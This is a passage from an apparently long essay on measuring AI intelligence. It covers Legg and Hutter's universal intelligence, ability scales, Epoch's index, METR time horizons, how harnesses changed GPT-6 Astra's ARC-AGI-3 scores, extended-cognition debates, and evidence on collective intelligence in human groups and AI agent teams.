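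Legg and Hutter admitted that the choice of language could change the ranking of agents, but expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent machines and simple languages. Leike and Hutter (2015) later showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the effect can be large. They considered AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score when it uses the same language as the test. In one possible world, the action AIXI would choose first leads to zero reward for ever, and any other first action leads to full reward for ever. If the test uses a language that describes this world briefly enough, the world gets almost all the weight, so AIXI scores close to 0 and any agent that starts differently scores close to 1. They also proved that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some language puts its score close to the maximum. They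 concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

These languages are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural, but nobody has found a principled way to say which languages are natural. One researcher tried to rank them by how easily each could simulate the others, and found that the calculation never converges. Requiring a short translator to some standard language doesn't help much, because someone still has to choose the standard. The theorems therefore show that the formula doesn't fix a ranking until someone picks a language, but not that every sensible choice would give a different ranking.

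### From a formula to a test

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly. To know that a program is the shortest description of something, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and no general method can identify all the ones that do.

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) avoided this problem by sampling. They generated random programs in a language with eight commands and used each program as an environment. A random process is less likely to produce a long program than a short one, so simple environments received more weight. They discarded any program that needed more than 1,000 steps to respond to an action.

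With long enough trials, the agents ranked in the expected order. An agent that acted at random scored zero, simple learners did better, and a practical approximation of AIXI scored highest. The results stayed much the same after small changes to the language. This is mildly reassuring, but Legg and Veness acknowledge that they tried only one basic design. They explain that a language suited to describing lists would favour agents that handle lists well.

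They also suggest that a more elaborate language could resemble the real world, with three-dimensional space and elementary physics. This would make the test more useful. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, since an agent that starts with knowledge of the Earth would do better here. But a tester who chose the language for that reason would give up some of the neutrality that made the formula attractive.

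In a related test that used small random mazes of up to nine states, people surprisingly did no better than Q-learning, a simple method that learns from reward which action works best in each situation. Legg and Veness suspect that random patterns suit algorithms better than people. They may well be right, though Legg and Hutter had already wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning programs. Settling the matter seems to require some prior idea of how intelligent people are. Legg and Hutter also based their informal definition on a survey of what experts, many of them psychologists, had written about intelligence. So even if the formula doesn't refer to people, researchers use them to judge whether it is a good one.

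### Reward, and what counts as the agent

Legg and Hutter represent every aim as a reward, which lets them use one scale for chess, driving and mathematics. But they concede that rewards don't come from the universe, and that people's sense of reward is internal. They put the reward in the environment because an agent that controlled it could give itself the maximum reward.

As a result, the score shows how well a system pursues goals set by someone else. A cat that ignores a treat will score badly whether it is stupid or just not hungry. A high score is evidence of capability, but doesn't show that a system has aims of its own. Reducing several aims to one number also requires someone to decide how much each matters. A hospital that wants diagnoses to be quick and safe would have to decide how many minutes an avoided error is worth.

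The formula also requires a clear boundary between one agent and its environment, to distinguish actions from internal events. But Legg and Hutter don't limit what can be inside the boundary, and mention that the agent could be a person pressing keys. It could also be a research team, or all 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes proof. In Sumner's translation project, a reviewer's comments would be observations if the agent were the instance of Claude that wrote the code, but internal events if the agent were the whole group.

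### Abilities that people, animals and machines might share

José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, has taken a more practical approach. In the 1990s he helped develop the C-Test, which consists of letter puzzles whose complexity he could calculate. In one, the solver has to continue the series a, d, g, j, and the answer is m. He and David Dowe later proposed a test that could in principle assess machines, animals and extraterrestrial life. He calls the measurement of mental abilities in any kind of subject "universal psychometrics". The *ADELE technical blog* attributes to him the idea that people, animals and machines may share a moderate number of basic abilities to different degrees.

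He also helped develop a set of ability scales for language models. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate what each test question demands and then work out how much of each demand a model can meet.

The researchers wrote 18 rubrics, each describing one demand a question can make, at levels from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven concern abilities such as logical reasoning, and five concern branches of knowledge. The other two concern how unusual a question is and how much work it takes. In one puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Predicting where Sally will look for the marble when she returns might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with numbers. The separate scale for the amount of work is useful because some benchmark designers make questions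 harder by combining many easy ones. Ten simple sums give a model more chances to make a mistake than one does, but they don't require more mathematical ability.

OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people rated a sample and then agreed on a level for each item. The correlation between their ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86, where 1 would mean both ranked the items in the same order.

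To find a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues take the questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other, and fit a curve to the model's success rate at each level of demand. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. Its average score on those questions was 62%. Adding enough copies of the hardest ones would lower that average below 40% but leave the estimated ability at 4.3. The estimate also doesn't depend on how other models perform, unlike the general factor that Krakauer calculated.

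We can use the scales to predict results on new questions. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, we should expect the model to fail because the second demand exceeds its ability. For more precise predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program on the demand ratings and each model's earlier results.

*Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises how well the method worked on unfamiliar tasks. The predicted chances of success differed from the actual success rates by about 2 percentage points on average, compared with 7.5 for a language model trained to make the same predictions. But the method was only slightly better than that model at identifying which questions would be answered correctly. Its main advantage was more reliable probabilities, which would help a company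 decide how much human checking a new task needs.

The rubrics still depend a lot on people. Zhou and colleagues drew on human psychology as well as research on animals and AI, and they measure the amount of work in a task by how long a competent person would take. They left out some human categories that Hendrycks and colleagues include, such as working memory and processing speed, because they consider these uninformative about machines. They also deny that human ratings are the standard of correctness, and regard successful prediction as further support for a rubric. This is a good answer to the charge of bias, since a scale drawn from human psychology can still predict what machines do. But they tested the rubrics on 15 language models using text alone, so their results are not yet evidence that the same scales would work for an octopus or a robot.

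### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, works out the difficulty of benchmarks from models' scores rather than from human ratings. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, its Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, which can compare two models that never took the same test, provided that other models link their results.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score on a benchmark is

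1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope is how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The benchmarks ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08 respectively, so a model with a capability of 150 should score about 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML. Epoch estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the published scores.

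The numbers have no natural zero or unit, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale. In September 2026, Epoch scored GPT-6 Astra at 167. On the curves above, a model at that level should score about 99% on ARC-AGI and 85% on WeirdML.

This calculation uses no human scores. A benchmark that any child could pass would count as very difficult if models failed it. People still choose the benchmarks, though, and a different collection could favour different models. The index also assumes that one number can summarise a model's abilities. That is a reasonable approximation for language models, whose scores tend to rise and fall together, but it may not work for people. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a LessWrong post, tried adding human results and called a scale shared by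 people and models "arguably quite objectionable", because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models. The post tried four scales instead.

### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures their abilities by how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The model is usually several times faster.

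METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to attempt the tasks, most of which involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they work with little background knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. An employee who already knew the code might finish much sooner. METR then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to human time. The model's horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

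METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is about 12 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". This is probably because the suite has few long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists 228 tasks, of which only 31 take people eight hours or more. If a model succeeds at most of those, METR has to guess the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. METR doesn't appear to have published a horizon for GPT-6 Astra.

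Even below 16 hours, the figures depend heavily on the tasks. GPT-5's horizon was about 137 minutes on the original set and 214 minutes after METR enlarged it in January 2026. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. The human times are uncertain too. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that correcting for errors in them might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

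Human time is a useful measure because models tend to fail more often on tasks that take people longer. But the relationship differs greatly between kinds of work. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen, and puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. So a 12-hour horizon on software tasks doesn't mean a model can do whatever a person can do in 12 hours.

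### Where people remain in each measure

| Measure | Choice of tasks | Difficulty or weight | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Every environment a computer could simulate | Length of a program in a language someone chooses | Reward |
| Ability scales | Existing benchmarks | Rubrics written by people and applied by GPT-4o | Level on a rubric |
| Epoch index | 41 existing benchmarks | Scores of other models | Distance between two chosen models |
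| METR's time horizon | Mostly software work | Time a skilled person needs | Time a skilled person needs |

Universal intelligence depends least on people, but nobody can calculate it exactly, and its rankings depend on an arbitrary choice of language. Epoch's measure doesn't use people to define its unit or rate difficulty, but it still relies on tests that people chose or wrote. The ability scales still use a human description of each demand, and METR's measure depends on people the most.

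These forms of dependence limit the measures to different degrees. Epoch could add a benchmark of problems that no person can solve, as long as someone could mark the answers. METR couldn't assign such problems a length, because there would be no human completion time to record.

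## Where does the system being tested end?

Legg and Hutter's formula requires a boundary between an agent and its environment, but they leave the tester to draw it. With a language model, a small change in the boundary can change the result substantially. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the second score and claimed that the model "saturates" the test.

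### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple video games without instructions, so players have to discover what the controls do and how to win. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, a model's credit for a level is the number of actions people need divided by the number the model takes, squared. If people need 10 actions and the model takes 20, the model gets 25%. Astra's 62.7% therefore reflects efficiency as well as success, and is not the share of games it won.

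A game can take hundreds of actions, and the harness determines what information the model still has when it chooses each one. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and uses "compaction", which means summarising a conversation that has grown too long.

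ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, including these four:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two famous scores come from different effort levels, but the gap within a single row is just as striking. The small differences in the last column mean little because ARC Prize runs each configuration only once.

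Astra did better in the Provider Adapter harness with no reasoning than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. This suggests that its main difficulty was retaining what it had learned. In the Standard harness, Astra also scored higher with no reasoning than with a little, which ARC Prize doesn't explain. Perhaps a model without private reasoning works through problems in its visible reply, which the harness can preserve.

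ARC Prize treats the Standard result as the like-for-like figure because every model faces the same conditions. If each company supplied its own harness, nobody could tell a better model from better software around it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how many reports, including TNW's own, made this kind of mistake by comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had used the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's Standard score of 62.7%, which is still a huge improvement.

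ARC Prize also worries that engineers can put their own knowledge of the games into a harness. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one of these harnesses. In another game, it scored 0% either way. To show the danger, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying moves that people had made.

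This worry hardly applies to the Provider Adapter, which manages memory and gives no advice about the games. So the 99.9% is strong evidence that Astra can work out games like these when it has access to its earlier reasoning. In Millière and Rathkopf's terms, forgetting was an auxiliary factor, and the score rose when ARC Prize removed it. The 62.7% shows how well Astra does when it has to take its own notes, and how it compares with other models under that restriction. Both figures measure the model together with its software, because no model can play without software to show it the game and carry out its moves.

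### Other models in other harnesses

OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, and also its oldest moves once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI switched on retained reasoning and compaction without changing the model. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

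OpenAI ran this test and sells the features it recommended, but the comparison is unusually informative because so little changed. OpenAI argues that the generic harness was unfair to a model trained to use its earlier reasoning. That seems right, but a test that gives each model its maker's preferred settings compares products. Comparing how different models perform under the same conditions still requires the generic harness.

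NVIDIA reports that Claude Opus 5 completed all 183 levels of the public games, scoring 100%, inside an agent system called AVO, which gives the model a lasting memory and a supervisor that redirects it when it stops making progress. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the same model only 30.16%. NVIDIA warns that the difference doesn't measure AVO's contribution, since the reasoning settings and the rest of the set-up also differed. The games differed too, because ARC Prize bases its official scores on private ones. But the same model had also completed all 183 public levels in VISTA, a harness with a different design, so its success doesn't seem to depend on one company's software.

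### How a cockpit remembers

Researchers who study people at work face a similar choice of boundary. As an airliner slows to land, its crew must extend the wing flaps and slats at the right speeds to keep it from stalling. Those speeds depend on the aircraft's weight. At 122,000 pounds, an MD-80 should fly no slower than 227 knots with its flaps and slats retracted, and land at 128 knots with the flaps fully extended.

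In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), Hutchins explains how crews keep track of their landing speeds. He was a cognitive scientist and pilot who had observed more than 100 flights from the cockpit. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, one pilot reads the plane's weight from a gauge and finds the matching card in a booklet. The card lists the speeds for that weight, so the pilot doesn't have to calculate them. The pilot leaves the card where both pilots can see it and reads out the speeds. Each pilot then slides small markers, called speed bugs, to those speeds on the rim of an airspeed dial.

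As the aircraft slows, the needle moves towards a marker called a bug, and the pilot who is flying calls for the next wing setting. By then, the pilots only have to see that the needle is close to the marker and know which setting goes with it, so neither has to recall the number 227.

Hutchins thinks it is a mistake to call the bugs a memory aid, as most people would, because they don't improve the pilots' memories. The bugs give the pilots an easier task, and the cockpit as a whole does the remembering.

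Cognitive scientists explain a person's behaviour by asking how the mind represents information and transforms one representation into another. Hutchins's argument depends on asking the same questions about the cockpit. The speeds begin as print, become spoken words, and end up as positions on a dial. The cockpit creates a record, stores it and later uses it to guide action, which is why he calls the process memory. A researcher can also see the cards and bugs directly, but has to infer what is inside a pilot's head.

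This approach explains things that a study of one pilot's memory would miss. For example, the crew usually puts the card a few inches below the weight gauge, which makes it easy to notice that someone chose the wrong card. But Hutchins gives a simplified account of standard procedures and doesn't report an experiment. He also says that we can't know how well the pilots themselves remember the speeds. His study shows that the cockpit is a useful unit for explaining this task, but researchers can choose another unit for another purpose, such as the individual pilot for an eyesight test.

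### Otto's notebook

In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made the bolder claim that part of a person's mind can be outside the body. They imagined a woman called Inga who hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. They also imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. When he hears about the exhibition, he looks up the address in his notebook and goes there too.

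Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. If he had written "51st Street" by mistake, he would have gone there, and we would naturally say he had a false belief.

Clark and Chalmers defend this with what became known as the parity principle, which holds that if something in the outside world does a job we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head, it is part of the person's thinking while it does that job. One of their examples is the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players often rotate a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit. This takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, compared with about 1,000 to rotate the shape in the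 imagination. We would probably call the rotation thinking if a brain implant did it, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently.

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa object that a thing doesn't become part of someone's thinking just by being connected to a thinker. They joke that a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 "because it was coupled to the mathematician." They argue that we have to look at what happens inside the thing, which requires an account of what makes a process mental. In *The bounds of cognition* (2001), they had accepted that thinking could extend beyond the body but argued that nobody had shown that it does.

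Shapiro (2009), reviewing Adams and Aizawa's later book, *The Bounds of Cognition*, highlights their distinction between an extended cognitive system and extended cognition. For example, a central heating system heats a house, although its thermostat heats nothing. In the same way, Otto and his notebook could form a system that finds museums while all the thinking happens in Otto.

Clark (2006) replied, and others have defended the argument since. In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams (not Fred Adams) and Maher deny that the argument commits the fallacy in the joke. The argument about Otto relies on the job the notebook does, so merely carrying a notebook around would not be enough. A neuron doesn't think that 2 + 2 = 4 either, yet it can be part of something that does. But Adams and Maher agree that the joke raises a good question about when thinking spreads across a connected system. They suggest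 that the whole system must take responsibility for the meaning of what it does.

The reply answers the charge of a simple fallacy, but the parity principle still requires us to know which processes we would call thinking if they happened in the head. Adams and Aizawa can fairly ask for an account of what makes a process count.

### A calculator, a memory file or a thousand attempts

A tester can design a test without settling this argument. Clark and Chalmers accept that the abilities we always carry in our brains are interesting in their own right, so they could consistently test Otto without his notebook. Adams and Aizawa could also consistently test an accountant with a spreadsheet, since they can care about the accounts without believing that the spreadsheet does any thinking. What a tester should allow depends on the purpose of the test and on what the human comparison group had.

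*VISTA* (2026) describes ARC-AGI-3's human study, in which 486 members of the public took part. Ten people tried each game for the first time, with at most 30 minutes to finish it. They had no pen and paper and couldn't run code, but they could use their own memories and keep track of their reasoning from one move to the next.

There is a good case for letting a model keep a memory file that it writes during the test, because it gives the model something every human player already had. Adams and Aizawa might deny that reading stored text is remembering, but the comparison with human players could still be fair. But if an engineer who has seen the games writes strategies into the file beforehand, the score partly measures what the engineer knows. ARC Prize's replay program is an extreme case, since it "remembers" every winning move without working out any of them.

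A calculator would ruin a test of mental arithmetic. Planning a household budget also requires arithmetic, but if planning is the skill being tested, a tester could reasonably give calculators to both the people and the models. The decision is harder when a model builds the tool itself. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze-like game with guards, Astra wrote programs that searched for routes and predicted the guards' patrols. This is impressive evidence of what Astra can do with a computer, but the human players had no computer, so ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

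Allowing a thousand attempts can make a weak system look excellent. If it has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is above 99.99%. But a correct answer is useful only if the user can identify it among the failures. A mathematician can do this for formal proofs by having a computer check them. A patient who received a thousand conflicting diagnoses might have no way to tell which was right. If the examiner uses an answer key to pick out the right diagnosis, the score greatly overstates how much the system would help the patient.

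ARC-AGI-3 discourages this kind of guessing by counting every action in a game. But it doesn't count reasoning steps, tool calls or retries inside the model, so a system can consider many possibilities before it moves. More computing can also raise a score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that an early version of o3 scored 75.7% on the first ARC test within a $10,000 limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

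The number of attempts matters for people too. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but it included a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level, so as many as eight may have failed. Comparing one run of a model with "100%" therefore means comparing it with the best of ten players. OpenAI estimates from the records of play that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, though it has an interest in a low human figure.

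### Reporting the whole configuration

Testers can avoid much of this dispute by reporting exactly what they tested. They should name the model, its reasoning setting, the harness and any tools. They should also state how many attempts the system had, how they chose the final answer, what the run cost, and how people helped, including any strategies they wrote into the harness. They should score each configuration separately and describe the human group's conditions in the same detail.

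ARC Prize's testing policy already does much of this. ARC Prize commits to separate, labelled results for the two harnesses, a declaration of any tools, and costs at retail prices. The policy also limits each run to $10,000, although all the published Astra runs cost more than that.

Laying out the ARC-AGI-3 results in this way makes it easier to see which comparisons are fair:

| Model and reasoning effort | Software around it | Games | Score |
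|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | Standard harness | Private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | Provider Adapter harness | Private | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | Official harness | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | Harness with retained reasoning and compaction | Public | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, high | Official harness | Private | 30.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, different setting | AVO | Public | 100% |

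The two Sol results differ only in the software. The Astra results also differ in reasoning effort, and the Opus results also differ in the games.

Cost can also affect how the results compare. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, less than the $26,098 for its 62.7% run. The better run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games in the private set. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

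The rule doesn't determine which score people should quote for Astra's capability. A company that plans to use the Provider Adapter's features has good reason to look at the 99.9%. ARC Prize thinks that a future AGI should manage with the Standard harness, and anyone who agrees will give more weight to the 62.7%. The rule also doesn't determine how much credit belongs to a model and how much to the engineers who built the software around it.

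It also leaves open where the model itself ends. Testers usually reach a company's model over the internet, and *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that they can't see whether the model uses tools of its own on the company's side. Features that start outside a model can also become part of it. Step-by-step reasoning began as a technique that outside researchers applied to GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into o1. If OpenAI built retained reasoning and compaction into Astra so that no harness could switch them off, Astra's score with the Standard harness would probably rise to nearly 100%. People would then call that the model's own score, even though Astra could already play just as well with the Provider Adapter.

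## Do groups achieve what no member can?

Testing a team as a single system gives a score for the team, but doesn't show whether working together made any difference. OpenAI's 10,000 agents may have found the Navier–Stokes proof by combining their ideas, or one agent may have found it alone, with the other 9,999 only making this happen sooner. To tell which, we need to know what the same resources would have achieved without teamwork.

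### What a group has to beat

The most obvious test of a group is whether it does better than its best member. Suppose one adviser is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions, two others are right about 60%, and they make their mistakes independently. A majority vote will be right 74% of the time, which is better than their average of 67%, but a client who knew which adviser was best would do better to ask her alone.

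To show that teamwork helps, a team of AI agents should also beat a single model with the same tools and amount of computing. Researchers often measure computing in tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. If five agents use five times as many tokens as one, they have an advantage that doesn't depend on teamwork, because the single agent could have used the extra tokens to make more attempts or check its work for longer.

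Finally, a group that talks should beat a simple vote, in which the members answer separately and never exchange a word. Take five members who are each right about 60% of yes-or-no questions. The majority is right when at least three of them are. If their errors are independent, the chances are:

| Members who are right | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² | 34.6% |
| Four | 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 | 25.9% |
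| Five | 0.6⁵ | 7.8% |

A group can do better than any of its members without discussion. If five members are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 68% of the time. If all five make identical mistakes, four of the votes add nothing and the group stays at 60%.

Copies of one model are more likely to make the same mistakes, because they have the same training and therefore the same gaps in knowledge. Developers usually add some randomness to a model's choice of words, so its copies don't always agree, and a vote can remove chance mistakes but not a misconception that the copies share. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each question in one half of a test, and a 30% chance on each question in the other half, where something in its training misleads it. On average it is right 60% of the time. A majority of five copies would be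 right 99% of the time on the first half and 16% on the second, or 58% overall, which is slightly worse than one copy alone. Voting works better when a question has many possible answers, since the right one can win with less than half the votes if the wrong answers are scattered.

A group that fails these comparisons may still be useful because it is fast. One instance of Claude could perhaps have translated all of Sumner's code alone, but it would have taken far longer than 11 days.

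### A general factor in human groups

Some people are better than others at many kinds of task, and psychologists have studied whether the same is true of groups. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) tested 699 people in two studies. They treated each group as a single test-taker and used factor analysis, the method Krakauer later applied to language models.

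In the first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. Their tasks included solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgements, planning a shopping trip and typing. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28. One factor accounted for 43% of the variance in the scores, and the next accounted for 18%. Each group then played checkers against a computer, and groups that scored higher on the main factor tended to do better, with a correlation of 0.52.

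The researchers' threshold for ruling out chance was about 28%, so the 43% reflects a real pattern, though a much weaker one than Krakauer found in language models.

The second study, of 152 groups with two to five members, gave a similar figure of 44%. Across both studies, the factor correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with the most intelligent member's (0.19). It correlated more strongly with social sensitivity (0.26), which the researchers measured by asking people to judge emotions from photographs of eyes. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower. Groups with more women scored higher, largely because women did better on the eyes test. A later study, *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, found that a first factor captured 41% of the variance even in groups that communicated only by text, as AI agents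 usually do.

These results suggest that some groups are generally better than others, but they don't show that groups are better than their members. The factor could be just as strong if every group did worse than its best member would have done alone. Woolley and colleagues had 63 people work alone on the second study's final task, an architectural design problem. They report that intelligence predicted how well these people performed but didn't reliably predict how well groups performed. They don't report whether the groups produced better designs than the people working alone.

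The weak link between collective and individual intelligence is the most disputed result from Woolley's team. In *Smart groups of smart people* (2016), Bates and Gupta argued that collective intelligence comes from the members' IQ. According to a summary of the paper on a psychology forum, they ran three studies with 312 people, and individual IQ explained about 80% of the differences in group performance. That would mean a correlation of about 0.9, whereas Woolley's correlation of 0.15 explains about 2% of the differences. Chance is unlikely to produce such a large gap, so the two teams probably differed in what they measured or how they measured it.

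Bates and Gupta did find a general factor. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021), a review of this research, lists it as capturing 40% of the variance in the first of the three studies and 50% in the second. The evidence therefore supports the existence of a factor better than it supports the claim that the factor is largely independent of IQ.

In 2017, according to Rowe and colleagues, Credé and Howardson reanalysed six samples from four earlier studies and concluded that the data didn't support a general factor with much influence over a wide range of group tasks. Rowe and colleagues then gathered 19 samples, with 1,359 groups. Every attempt by Woolley and her co-authors to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every attempt by independent researchers had partly or completely failed. About 80% of the studies were too small to detect the relevant correlations reliably.

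When Rowe and colleagues pooled the results, the factor had a correlation of 0.26 with performance on a further task, compared with 0.06 for the members' average IQ. However, the IQ figure comes from just five samples. Earlier reviews of group performance had put the correlation with average IQ at 0.28, which would make IQ about as good a predictor as the factor.

Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, analysed 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and firmly supported Woolley's position. They found that the way a group worked together best predicted its collective intelligence, followed by the members' individual skill. Their analysis is large, but it isn't an independent check, because Woolley and one of her co-authors on the 2010 paper took part in it.

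Even supporters have since reported more complicated results. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, analysed a dataset of the same size and found that a hierarchical model with three factors fitted well. They relate these factors to collective memory, attention and reasoning. *High-performing teams* summarises work by another group of researchers, who found a single factor only on well-structured tasks such as logic puzzles. Tasks that involved planning, creativity or conflict needed several factors. Groups therefore probably differ in a fairly general ability to solve puzzles, but researchers still can't say how much of that ability comes from the people in them.

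### More agents and more tokens

The evidence on AI teams is more direct, because researchers can give one agent the same task as a group. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that a team led by Claude Opus 4, with several smaller Claude Sonnet 4 agents as helpers, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's internal test of research tasks. The lead agent plans the search and gives each helper a goal, a format for its results and a limit on what to cover. The helpers search at the same time, and the lead agent combines their findings. One task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team found them by dividing the work, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

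Anthropic says teams work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". Its single agents use about four times as many tokens as a chat with a user, and its teams use about fifteen times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance.

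We can't conclude that tokens account for 80% of the 90.2% gain, since the two figures come from different tests. The 80% also describes how scores varied with token use, which doesn't establish how well a single agent would do with as many tokens as a team. Anthropic doesn't report that comparison or the scores behind the 90.2%, which could be a rise from 10% to 19% or from 50% to 95%.

But a single agent might not have been able to use the extra tokens, because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. In Anthropic's system, the lead agent saves its plan separately because it may lose earlier text once it passes 200,000 tokens. Each helper has its own window and sends back only its main findings. Dividing the work therefore lets the team draw on more material than any one member could hold. A single agent can partly get round the same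 limit by summarising its own work, known as compaction, which helped GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. A fair test would compare the team with one agent that could use compaction and had the same total number of tokens.

Better members can also improve a group's performance more than extra tokens can. Anthropic found that replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 produced a larger gain than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token limit.

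### Tasks that suit a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to compare teams and single agents with equal resources. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, for a total of 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. Instructions and tools stayed the same while the arrangement of the agents changed. Besides a single agent, they tried four kinds of team:

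- In an independent team, agents work separately and the system joins their results together without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, a lead agent hands out the work and checks it.
- In a decentralised team, all the agents debate with one another until they reach a consensus.
- A hybrid team has a lead agent and also lets the other agents exchange messages.

The average success rates for single agents and two of the team types were roughly as follows:

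| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Working from a command line | 34% | 35% | 28% |

Decentralised teams did slightly better than single agents on web research (35%) and office tasks (66%). On crafting, even the best team type, the hybrid, scored only 35%. Across all benchmarks and team types, the average change from using a team was close to zero. The last two rows of the table are the least certain, because each combination had only 20 tasks and its score could easily be wrong by 20 percentage points.

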